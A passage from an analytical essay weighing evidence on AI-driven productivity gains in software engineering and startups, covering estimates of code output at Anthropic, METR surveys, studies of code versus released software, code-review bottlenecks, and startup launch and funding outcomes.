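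| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI's main result is the rise from 2% to 8%, but the 2% is a poor baseline because it is only two days out of 101. The share was about 1% in the second half of 2025, when there was more data. Most of the increase came in the first half of 2026, as models improved quickly.

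The last row also shows that days with very high output are still uncommon. An engineer who works eight hours a day and gets a 3x speed-up on everything would produce 24 hours' worth of work every day. These engineers, who build a coding agent for a living, reached that level on about one day in twelve. On three days in four, they produced less than 12 hours' worth. They probably also spent time on reviews, meetings and code outside this repository, so the low totals don't prove that AI helped them little.

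The three judges mostly agreed on which pull requests were larger, with correlations of 0.95 or more, but agreed much less on how large they were. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. An error of the same size in every quarter couldn't create a rising trend, but it would change the percentages. If the judge with the highest estimates is right, and those estimates are about 1.6 times the middle judge's, then every day now recorded as 15 hours should be recorded as 24.

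Epoch AI gave the judges more time to think and access to the complete code, and their estimates barely changed, but those estimates could still be wrong. Epoch AI has no human estimates to compare them with, and Deng's check doesn't apply here because that judge read whole conversations, while these see only the finished code. If AI-written code became wordier over the year, the judges may have mistaken some of the extra length for extra work, although Epoch AI told them to give difficulty more weight than size.

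The 24-hour limit is also less strict than it looks, because Epoch AI infers working days from commit dates. An engineer who works on something for three days and commits it all on the third would appear to have done three days' work in one, with or without AI. This probably happened in every quarter, so it affects the level of the estimates more than the trend. Like Deng, Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

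### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged 8x as much code per day into the main program in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says the 8x almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

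METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much more a researcher at Anthropic achieves overall if this figure is right. Kwa starts with a standard economic formula, in which total output *Y* depends on the amount of code *C* and the amount of everything else *N*, such as planning, writing and running experiments:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises 8x and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked, which gives √8, or 2.83x. The same formula applies to METR's engineer who divides the day between documents and pull requests.

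The formula assumes researchers still spend half their time coding, but they may not. Kwa therefore tried a more general version, where σ measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else.

| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up on coding needed for 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
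| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

In the top row, researchers write code 23 times as fast but spend only a third as much time on it, so the amount of code rises about 8x. In the bottom row, they code 4.8 times as fast and spend much more time on it. The gain in output is nearly the same in every row, partly by luck, because σ has almost no effect when the increase in code is near 7.4x. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, and 8x would be impossible.

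AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allows for this, the gain falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x. The models also rely on a less plausible assumption, that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who did jobs both with and without access to AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per job when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's 8x by a central figure of 1.83 gives 4.4x, which lowers the gain in output to about 2x.

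Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, code per person was 2.5x its earlier level, and it still rose to 5.8x and then 8x in the next two quarters. Kwa also worries that researchers produce a lot of barely useful code, and that they code more than they should because coding with AI is fun. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone, not counting any help AI gives with the rest of the job.

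Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that a 2x gain is plausible but thinks Kwa concluded too much from a single measure. He suggests that AI might make code 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code might be of very low value. The 8x would then amount to about 2.7x as much real code, and Kwa's formula would give a gain of 1.6x.

The choice of β matters at least as much, and Kwa acknowledges that a more careful analysis would vary it. The table below varies β and includes the 21% that Meyer and colleagues found for professional developers before AI.

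| Share of time spent coding before AI | Taking the 8x at face value | Kwa's allowance for wordiness (4.4x) | Rush's allowances (2.7x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1.5x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| 70% | 4.3x | 2.8x | 2.0x |

The same report of 8x could therefore mean anything from a small gain to more than 4x. The bottom row best fits a founder who used to spend most of the day writing code.

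The 8x may also partly reflect a change in who contributed code, because it is an average over everyone who did so in the past year. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to matter much, and a study by Anthropic's own economists provides some support. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase can't come only from a change of staff. Sales per salesperson and the number of contracts processed rose too. However, people may take up a new tool just as they begin a busy project, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

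When each researcher becomes more productive, the company as a whole speeds up by less. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress. Kwa points out that progress also depends on computing power, and cites a rule of thumb that making researchers 2.83x as productive makes research only 1.77x as fast.

METR later spent 11 weeks examining the question inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly 2x its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,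 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Asking people

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent said they produced about 4x as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some Cadillac tasks. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

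*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the public can't tell what the fourfold figure means. METR (2026) raised similar objections to a survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report. It criticised the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the risk.

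METR ran its own survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The largest group was 129 academics and doctoral students, followed by 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and another 48 people were founders or managers. One question asked how much faster AI made their work. Three others asked about value, meaning what they, their team or its leaders would find valuable:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
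- how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

METR had expected a larger gap between the median answers, which were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. To show how speed can exceed value, it describes an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours, the speed-up for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, although the website may add little to the academic's research.

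METR asked about value in several ways, partly to test whether people's answers were consistent. The first and third questions should give the same result, since someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work would have produced half its value in one. The answers to those two differed noticeably, and answers to all three questions were moderately correlated. METR removed 10 of the 359 respondents because their answers were contradictory, and about a third of respondents raised no warning flags. The most common problem was an impossible division of working time.

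These checks can catch careless answers, but people can be consistently wrong. Respondents recalled a 1.3x gain in value for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x by March 2027. The developers in METR's first trial, in early 2025, believed they had gained 1.25x, close to the recalled 1.3x, but they had slowed down. The 2026 respondents had much better tools, so their 2x may be closer to the truth, but there is no measurement to compare it with.

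The people who answered were also unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, although many more of its own staff and their acquaintances did. About 70% of participants were paid, $200 on average. People who use AI heavily or work at startups reported larger gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR suspects, without much confidence, that they had learned from its earlier trial to distrust their impressions.

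METR also asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median respondent said 29% of their salary. That fits a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries with a language model, some people offered more than they earned, and employers get most of the benefit when their employees work faster.

The largest gains reported in the survey come closest to the claims founders make. Seven people reported a gain of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions, and METR looked at each case in detail. Two had published some of their work with AI, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain, at least judging by the public work. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this person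 had gained more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

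## How much of the faster coding reaches released software?

A startup earns nothing from code that never reaches a customer, but most of the records and surveys so far measure only how much people produce. Two groups of economists have studied how much of the extra code ends up in finished software, one using the public activity of individual programmers and the other using the internal records of several hundred companies. Both found that AI increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

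### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The developers had started using autocomplete in 2022 or agents in 2025, either the kind that works beside the developer or the kind that runs alone. Microsoft supplied usage records for Copilot. For other tools, the researchers looked for traces in public code. For example, Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, so they dated a developer's adoption to when that person first saved one.

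They matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers in 2025 used AI without leaving a public trace, so a supposed non-user from that year might have been a user. Real non-users from that year might also have been unusually inactive. They then compared how much each person's output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

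| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3x | 8.4x | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 1.5x | 2.9x | 3.9x |
| Commits | 1.4x | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.1x | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |

The last column contains the paper's best-known figures, which it gives as increases of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The column includes the work of agents that run alone, except in the bottom row, because those agents can't release software. The totals add percentages measured on different people in different years. If the developers who adopted agents in 2025 already had autocomplete, multiplying the gains would be better. That gives 3.3x for commits and 1.33x for releases, so the gap is no narrower.

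The 2.8x is also an average of each developer's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 50 to 100. The least active developers gained most. For the most active quarter, who averaged 20 to 25 commits a week, the same three gains add up to 1.9x.

The release figure also varies by tool. Developers who adopted Claude Code released 1.29x as often, while the estimates for Codex and GitHub's own supervised agent were almost exactly 1x. The researchers can't tell whether Claude Code was the better tool or attracted better programmers.

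### Can the comparison be trusted?

Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI to see how much of the gain came from people adopting a new tool just as a busy project began. The products were GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any computer. Commits jumped when people adopted either one, then fell back within about five weeks. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect, and Docker's effect settled at 1.23x, far below the 2.1x for agents that work beside the developer.

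Other checks support the same conclusion. Adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption. The 1.36x estimate for autocomplete falls within the range Cui and colleagues found in randomised trials of the same tool, though Demirer and Musolff also worked on those trials. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The gain didn't grow for autocomplete users in 2022, who had the same model throughout.

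The biggest uncertainty is probably how well releases measure output. The researchers took the projects each developer had recently worked on and counted how many put out a release each week. If a team releases once a month and now fits twice as many features into each release, the count stays the same. The 1.3x may therefore understate how much more software reached users. Releases are also rare, so the estimate covers only 2,800 of the study's roughly 17,300 Claude Code adopters. The others had worked on no project that released anything in the weeks before adoption.

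The sample leaves out people who started programming because of AI, because it includes only people who were active on GitHub at least 11 weeks earlier. Founders such as Jon Cheney and Kostiantyn Vlasenko wouldn't qualify.

### The weak-link model

Code has to pass through several stages before release, and at each one somebody has to turn the previous stage's output into something larger by deciding which changes belong together, checking a pull request, or judging that a version is ready. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a weak-link model, in which plenty of one input can only partly make up for a shortage of another. The model is related to Amdahl's law but also has a parameter for how easily one input replaces the other.

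For a single stage, suppose AI multiplies the material arriving from the stage before by *A*, while human effort stays the same. Let *w* be the weight on that material and 1 − *w* the weight on human effort. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures, as in Kwa's calculation, how easily one can replace the other. The gain in the stage's output is

(*w* × *A*^ρ + 1 − *w*)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

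The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. The formula then becomes

1 / (*w*/*A*³ + 1 − *w*)^(1/3)

Consider a simple case with two inputs, AI-written code and human effort, each given a weight of 0.5 for illustration. If AI doubles the amount of code, output rises to 1/(0.0625 + 0.5)^(1/3), or 1.21x. With ten times as much code, it rises to 1.26x. With unlimited code, the AI-code term falls to zero and output is 1/0.5^(1/3), still 1.26x. In this example, output can rise by only about 26% unless people put in more effort, however much code the AI writes.

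The researchers' own estimate of *w* is 0.75, which raises the ceiling for one stage to 1.59x. But the model has five stages after coding, and if we apply the formula to each in turn, unlimited code would multiply releases by only about 1.09.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling for one stage, equal weights | Ceiling for one stage, weight of 0.75 on AI's material |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26x | 1.59x |
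| 0.5 | 2x | 4x |
| 0.75 | 8x | 64x |
| 1 or more | None | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1/(1 − *w*), the same as in Amdahl's law. A small change in the elasticity changes the ceiling a lot, so the accuracy of the 0.25 estimate matters.

The estimate isn't very firm. The researchers chose the two parameters to fit five numbers, the gains from autocomplete at each stage after coding, and assumed the same values for every stage. They call the model highly stylised and the result suggestive. Most of the fall in those numbers comes at the first step, from 3.3x in lines of code to 1.5x in files. The estimate therefore depends heavily on lines of code, the measure that wordy AI code distorts most. The researchers reply that this isn't a concern for autocomplete because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion, but a developer may accept more lines than they would have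 typed.

The model also holds human effort fixed, so its 26% ceiling applies to a team that doesn't change how it spends its time. Developers who spend less time typing can spend more on everything else. In the equal-weights example with unlimited code, output rises in proportion to human effort, so putting 1.5 times as much effort into the later work would raise output to 1.26 × 1.5, or 1.89x.

### More apps, but no more users

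Demirer and colleagues also counted new software in four marketplaces. These counts include work by people who had never programmed before, if they published it there.

| Marketplace | New apps a month before agents became common | New apps a month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 | About 100,000 |
| Google Play Store | 42,000, after years of decline | About 60,000 |
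| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 in 2023 | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | | No acceleration |

The increase on Google Play is hard to interpret because Google removes many apps. Growth in the number of extensions on the Chrome store had already sped up in 2024, before agents were common. Apple's store shows the clearest break in the trend.

To measure use, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. They had this data for every store except SourceForge. Between 2024 and 2025, the total was roughly flat for Apple and Google Play and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new apps with almost no audience also grew. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. On Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from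 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues give two explanations that their data can't distinguish. The extra apps may be worse, because AI makes publishing easier while testing, polishing and adapting an app to what people want still take as long as before. Or the apps may be as good as ever but compete for the same limited attention, since search rankings and word of mouth don't expand when more apps appear. Use may also lag behind releases, as the researchers had little more than a year of data since agents arrived.

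They go further and conclude that consumers haven't gained from finding apps that suit them better, which seems too strong. On Apple's store, the share of apps reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number reaching ten ratings still rose if new apps increased by more than 1.5x, and new apps at least doubled by April 2026. Ratings also miss a lot of business software, which companies often sell outside these stores and which may have only a few dozen customers who each pay a lot.

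The correct explanation matters less to a founder than the fact that publishing became easier but finding users did not. Vlasenko found the same with his breathing app, Respiro.

### Inside 718 companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Harvard economists Chen and Stratton studied companies instead of individuals. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code, meetings, use of AI tools, and tasks in Jira, a program companies use to assign and track work.

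They used staggered difference-in-differences, where "staggered" means that firms adopt agents at different times. Suppose firm A starts using agents in March and firm B in October. Between February and June, A's developers go from 100 to 138 pull requests a month, while B's, still without agents, go from 100 to 115. A's output would probably have grown by about as much as B's anyway, so the estimated effect of agents is 1.38/1.15, or 1.2x. When B adopts agents, firms that haven't yet done so serve as its comparison.

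The method works only if A and B would have grown at the same rate without agents. Chen and Stratton think this assumption is reasonable because the adoption date depends largely on how long legal approval, security checks and pilots take. But a company may rush those steps because it has big plans, and the method would then count some of the growth from those plans as an effect of AI.

| | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
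|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1.12x (could be chance) | 1.30x |
| Commits | 1.09x | 1.20x |
| Pull requests | 1.05x (could be chance) | 1.23x |
| Completed work | No clear change | No clear change, at most 1.12x |

Chen and Stratton measured completed work by counting the Jira tasks that a firm resolved, which happens once the code is in use, and the larger projects that it finished. Both counts rose slightly, by amounts that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out a rise above 1.12x for agents, so at most about half of the 1.23x gain in pull requests reached finished work. AI might have led firms to take on larger tasks, which would hide a gain, but they found no change in how long a typical task should take an engineer.

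These gains are for whole firms, including employees who hardly used the tools, so they are weak evidence of what a heavy user can do. The firms also have established products, customers and approval procedures, which a new startup doesn't have.

Chen and Stratton found that code review was the bottleneck. After agents arrived, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, adds that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled, although pull requests didn't get bigger. That suggests the submitted code was worse, in which case hiring more reviewers wouldn't fix the cause. Stricter approval rules after system failures could also explain part of the rise. One junior engineer told the economists that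 only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week.

Jellyfish, describing an earlier version of the study, suggests that engineers may spend the saved time on testing or cleaning up old code, and that cautious companies may give AI low-risk maintenance instead of features customers would notice. Some of that work could be valuable without increasing the number of completed tasks.

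The figures above come from the paper's August version. The economists updated it on November 14 with data up to August 2026, covering 655 firms and 445 million recorded events. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reads the update as further evidence that AI produces code faster than developers can read it.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

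The company got close to 2x only in the tenth month, and hardly anything changed when the order went out. The researchers used the same kind of staggered comparison as Chen and Stratton, with each developer's earlier output as the baseline. Developers' pull requests rose to about 1.12x their earlier level when they began using AI, and to 1.5x as they used it more, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. That adjustment may remove some of AI's effect, since nearly everyone was using more AI in the same months. But developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

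People don't seem to have split many changes in two to reach the public target. The added pull requests were larger than before, and more of them were new features or bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

The gain was larger in code started since 2022 and almost absent in older code. This supports the conjecture by Michels and colleagues that AI helps most with new code, although METR's second trial did not support it.

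Because of the extra pull requests, each reviewer handled about twice as many as before. Within months of the order, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers didn't undo or fix merged changes any more often than before.

That last result is encouraging, but it counts only faults that someone noticed and traced to a particular change. The study also stopped at the merge, so it didn't measure how many more features customers received. Chen and Stratton found that a gain in pull requests can largely disappear between the merge and delivery to customers.

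### Longer reviews and more faults

Other data from companies are more worrying. Michels and colleagues cite team records in which the time spent on code review rose to 5.4 times its earlier level. *Software Development Bottlenecks*, an article on the website of the software company Anadea, reports figures from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics and studied 22,000 developers over two years. When AI use was at its highest, a merged pull request was 3.4 times as likely to cause a fault in the live product, and pull requests waited 2.6 times as long for a review to start. The share of pull requests that nobody reviewed was 1.3 times as high.

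If a company merges 1.23 times as many pull requests, as in Chen and Stratton's data, and each is 3.4 times as likely to cause a fault, it has 4.2 times as many faults to fix. Engineers would be repairing the live product instead of building new features, which would use up much of the time that agents save.

I would not expect most companies to see a rise that large.

 

The figures come second-hand from a company that sells analytics, and they conflict with the steady rate of reverted changes that He and colleagues found. Both may be right, because a company with automated review and a generous AI budget could well catch faults that others miss. In earlier research on open-source projects that adopted Cursor, He and colleagues found that the faster work came with a lasting drop in quality.

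### Will the bottleneck ease?

The gap between code and releases may be temporary, because agents could take over review and companies could reorganise around them. Records of individual developers give this some support. For agents that work beside the developer, the weak-link model would predict gains of about 1.3x in commits and 1.09x in releases if the agents only wrote code. The actual gains were 2.1x and 1.2x, so these agents must already be helping with later stages. Agents that run alone increase a developer's pull requests by a larger proportion than their commits. The bottleneck has moved to later stages with each generation of tools, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap to narrow if that continues.

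Agents also review a lot of code already. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. Even so, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones, and 14% had clear, consistent standards for reviewing them. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about reviewing AI-written code.

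A survey of 2,590 people at a large software company casts more doubt on automated review. Developers said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), another AI-written summary. Developers with heavier queues may have been more likely to use the tools, so this doesn't prove that the tools don't help.

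A small increase in code can cause long delays when reviewers are already near capacity. Suppose a team can review 100 pull requests a week and receives 95. If agents raise that by 23%, to 117, the backlog grows by 17 a week. After ten weeks, a new pull request waits behind 170 others, nearly two weeks' work. Ronacher, a programmer, warns that a larger queue only postpones the problem, and that a team eventually has to limit or turn away work. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote.

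Some of those changes may not be worth reviewing. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, and that this filter is gone. If he is right, some of the queue is Cadillac tasks, and a team could shorten it by dropping them.

Reorganising can also help. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams, more people on the last stages of a project, and AI to cut the paperwork around approvals. Atlassian, which makes Jira, reports that a team of five skipped its usual planning meetings and procedures and produced about 5x as much per engineer as a comparable project built the traditional way. The company measured output by the size and complexity of the code, so the figure is open to the same doubts as any other count of code. Atlassian also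 sells tools for this kind of work. Individual habits may work against these gains. Scientific American cites a 2025 working paper from Harvard Business School indicating that open-source developers with AI may spend less time reviewing contributions and more time writing code.

If the quality of the drafts is the problem, better models would help because reviewers would send back fewer of them. Most of the data on releases and completed work end in early 2026, before the strongest current models came out, so today's gains are probably larger. It is hard to say how much larger, because better agents also produce more code to check.

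Review is a smaller obstacle for a new startup than for the companies in these studies. One or two founders can merge a change without waiting a week for a senior colleague, and few users suffer if it breaks. Review becomes more important once customers depend on the product. Even if agents reviewed code perfectly, that would not solve the flat use of new apps, a problem founders reach earlier when they build faster.

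## Do startups that use AI launch, raise money or earn revenue sooner?

Most companies in the studies of code and releases already had products and customers. New startups leave fewer records, so economists track them by publicly dated events such as company registrations, product launches and funding rounds. Because economists rarely know which founders used AI, they estimate how much AI could help each kind of startup, then check whether the startups it could help most did better than the others after a tool came out.

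### Earlier funding

Heller and Asam (2024) studied the release of GitHub Copilot, which mattered most to startups that develop software. After the release, those startups raised their first funding in about 20% less time than comparable startups, according to the abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*. That is a speed-up of 1.25x, for example about ten months instead of twelve.

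Raising money earlier doesn't necessarily mean having a product earlier. Investors often back a prototype, and some back a founder who has no software. A founder who can show a demo sooner may still need as long as before to build a product that customers can rely on.

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, have also changed how they invest. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* that after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the firms that had invested most in markets exposed to generative AI made about 8% more first investments and cut the average size by 12%. A small sum is probably easier to raise early, whether or not the startup has built anything faster.

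Gupta and colleagues also followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They measured each startup's exposure to generative AI by averaging existing scores for the jobs its staff held just before ChatGPT's release. Each score is the share of an occupation's tasks that generative AI could affect. If half the staff work in an occupation that scores 40% and half in one that scores 20%, the startup's exposure is 30%, close to the average of 31%.

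The paper's main results are for a startup with 100% exposure, far more than any ordinary startup has. The right-hand column below scales them down to a 10-percentage-point difference in exposure, a typical gap between two startups in the sample.

| After ChatGPT's release | 100% exposure against none | 10 points more exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.92x | 0.99x |
| Code contributions on GitHub | 1.64x | 1.05x |
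| Chance of being in the top fifth for sales per employee | 1.20x | 1.02x |
| Chance of raising venture capital | 1.21x | 1.02x |
| Chance of a late-stage funding round | 1.59x | 1.06x |

The differences between real startups are therefore small. But every startup in the sample could use ChatGPT, and the comparison misses any gain they shared, so AI may still have helped all of them a lot.

Other studies disagree on whether startups that use AI raise more or less money. In *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools*, Impink and Wright compared similar software startups and found that those using generative AI for product development raised 15% less, especially where many competitors used it too. Startups that aimed at broad markets and adopted it within six months of its release raised 30% more. Investors may be wary of a product that rivals can copy quickly. But a startup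 that builds cheaply may ask for less money, so the amount raised is a poor measure of progress.

### More launches, slightly sooner

Product Hunt is a website where founders present new digital products and users vote for the ones they like. It records launches, which often happen before a company has investors or legally exists. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) uses it to study 59,642 first launches between 2020 and mid-2025.

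The study sorted 85 product categories by how many launches ran directly on website builders such as Replit, which suggests heavy use of AI. It then compared the top half with the bottom half before and after the third quarter of 2022, when Copilot had just become widely available. First launches rose 1.42x in the top half relative to the bottom half. The median time from a working website to a launch fell by 17%, a speed-up of 1.2x. The median venture in the sample took about five months, so the saving is nearly four weeks.

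That is the most direct measurement of whether startups launch sooner, and it is nowhere near months turning into minutes. It has several weaknesses, though:

- The clock starts when the website works, so it misses any time AI saved before then.
- Launches in the low-AI categories also sped up a little, which hides part of the gain.
- The extra launches may be simpler products, which would lower the median even if nobody built a given product faster.
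- Cao and Bhatia sorted the categories partly by launches that took place after AI arrived, so a category could count as high-AI because quick launches had taken off there.

The data also end in mid-2025, when companies had only just begun to sell coding agents widely.

AI had no clear effect on whether the average venture later raised venture capital. The effect was 1.4 percentage points higher for founders whose last job was in computing than for others, and 2.9 points lower for founders who came from management. Technical founders may know better how to use the tools. But founders without a technical background launched just as many extra products, so the technical founders' advantage appeared only after launch.

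### Who starts companies, and who does well

Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, counted 160,143 launches on Product Hunt from April 2020 to July 2025. Annual launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and were nearly double the 2022 level by 2025. Solo founders accounted for most of the growth. By 2025 their launches had risen almost 1.9x relative to team launches, and this relative increase was largest in fields where founders used to need partners, such as financial technology.

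Teams made 50% of the products in the daily top ten before ChatGPT and 53% afterwards, even though their share of all launches fell by two percentage points. Teams of five or more increased their share of the top ten the most, while solo founders and pairs lost share.

Votes are an imperfect measure of quality, because a team of five can ask more friends and colleagues to vote than a smaller team can. The top ten also has the same number of places however many products launch, and founders who launch sooner now face many more competitors. The average launch's chance of a place fell from about 12% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

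It is less clear whether the new products resemble each other. Kim, Kang and Song found that solo founders' products had rarer combinations of category tags after ChatGPT. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, cites an analysis of 291,314 Product Hunt launches in which the share with distinctive ideas fell from 25% to 16%. An unusual set of tags can still describe a familiar idea, so both findings may be right.

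Official records show the same growth in small ventures. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) mapped more than 12 million companies registered in China from 2021 to 2024 onto cells of about 5 square kilometres. They classed a cell as rich in AI skills if someone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, then compared these cells with others in the same city before and after ChatGPT's release.

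Each cell with AI patents gained about five extra new companies per quarter. Across China, that is roughly 51,000 a quarter, or 6.0% of all new companies. Small companies account for the whole increase, and registrations of larger ones fell. New companies also had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and fewer of their founders had recently started another company. When the researchers used patents unrelated to AI instead, the effect largely disappeared, so the increase wasn't just a result of inventive neighbourhoods doing well.

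A patent from 2015 is only a rough guide to who used AI in 2023, and a registered company may never sell anything. Still, research elsewhere has found a similar pattern. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2025) found 1.2x as much startup formation in industries more exposed to generative AI. These studies show that more people are starting companies, but they can't show that AI made founders faster, because many of the new founders, like Kostiantyn Vlasenko with his breathing app, might otherwise have built nothing.

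### Smaller teams

*AI-Native Firms*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry, using companies from Y Combinator and venture-backed American firms first funded between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native startups had 25% fewer employees, with a larger share of engineers and fewer managers and beginners. If one engineer could do the work of five or ten, as Garry Tan suggested, the difference in size should be much larger. Investors valued the two groups about the same, so the AI-native startups were worth about 1.33 times as much per employee.

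Even that figure may overstate how much working with AI helps. Many of these startups sell AI products, which investors were keen to fund, and the researchers conclude that building AI into the product explains much of why they stay small. But most of these companies started before coding agents worked well, and a startup founded in 2026 could be much leaner.

### A trial with 515 startups

The best evidence on revenue comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a randomised experiment with 515 young companies on an INSEAD programme for founders. More than half had already launched a product, and about a third had revenue.

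Every startup received AI models, training in how to use them and about $25,000 in credits for AI services and other tools, according to Buteau's summary in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. The two groups differed only in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 startups in the control group studied standard topics such as customer profiles. The other 255 studied how companies had reorganised their work around AI. At Gamma, for example, a single product manager could release features without an engineering team.

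| | Startups that studied AI reorganisation, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 1.44x |
| Tasks completed | 1.12x |
| Chance of having launched a product | 4.7 percentage points higher |
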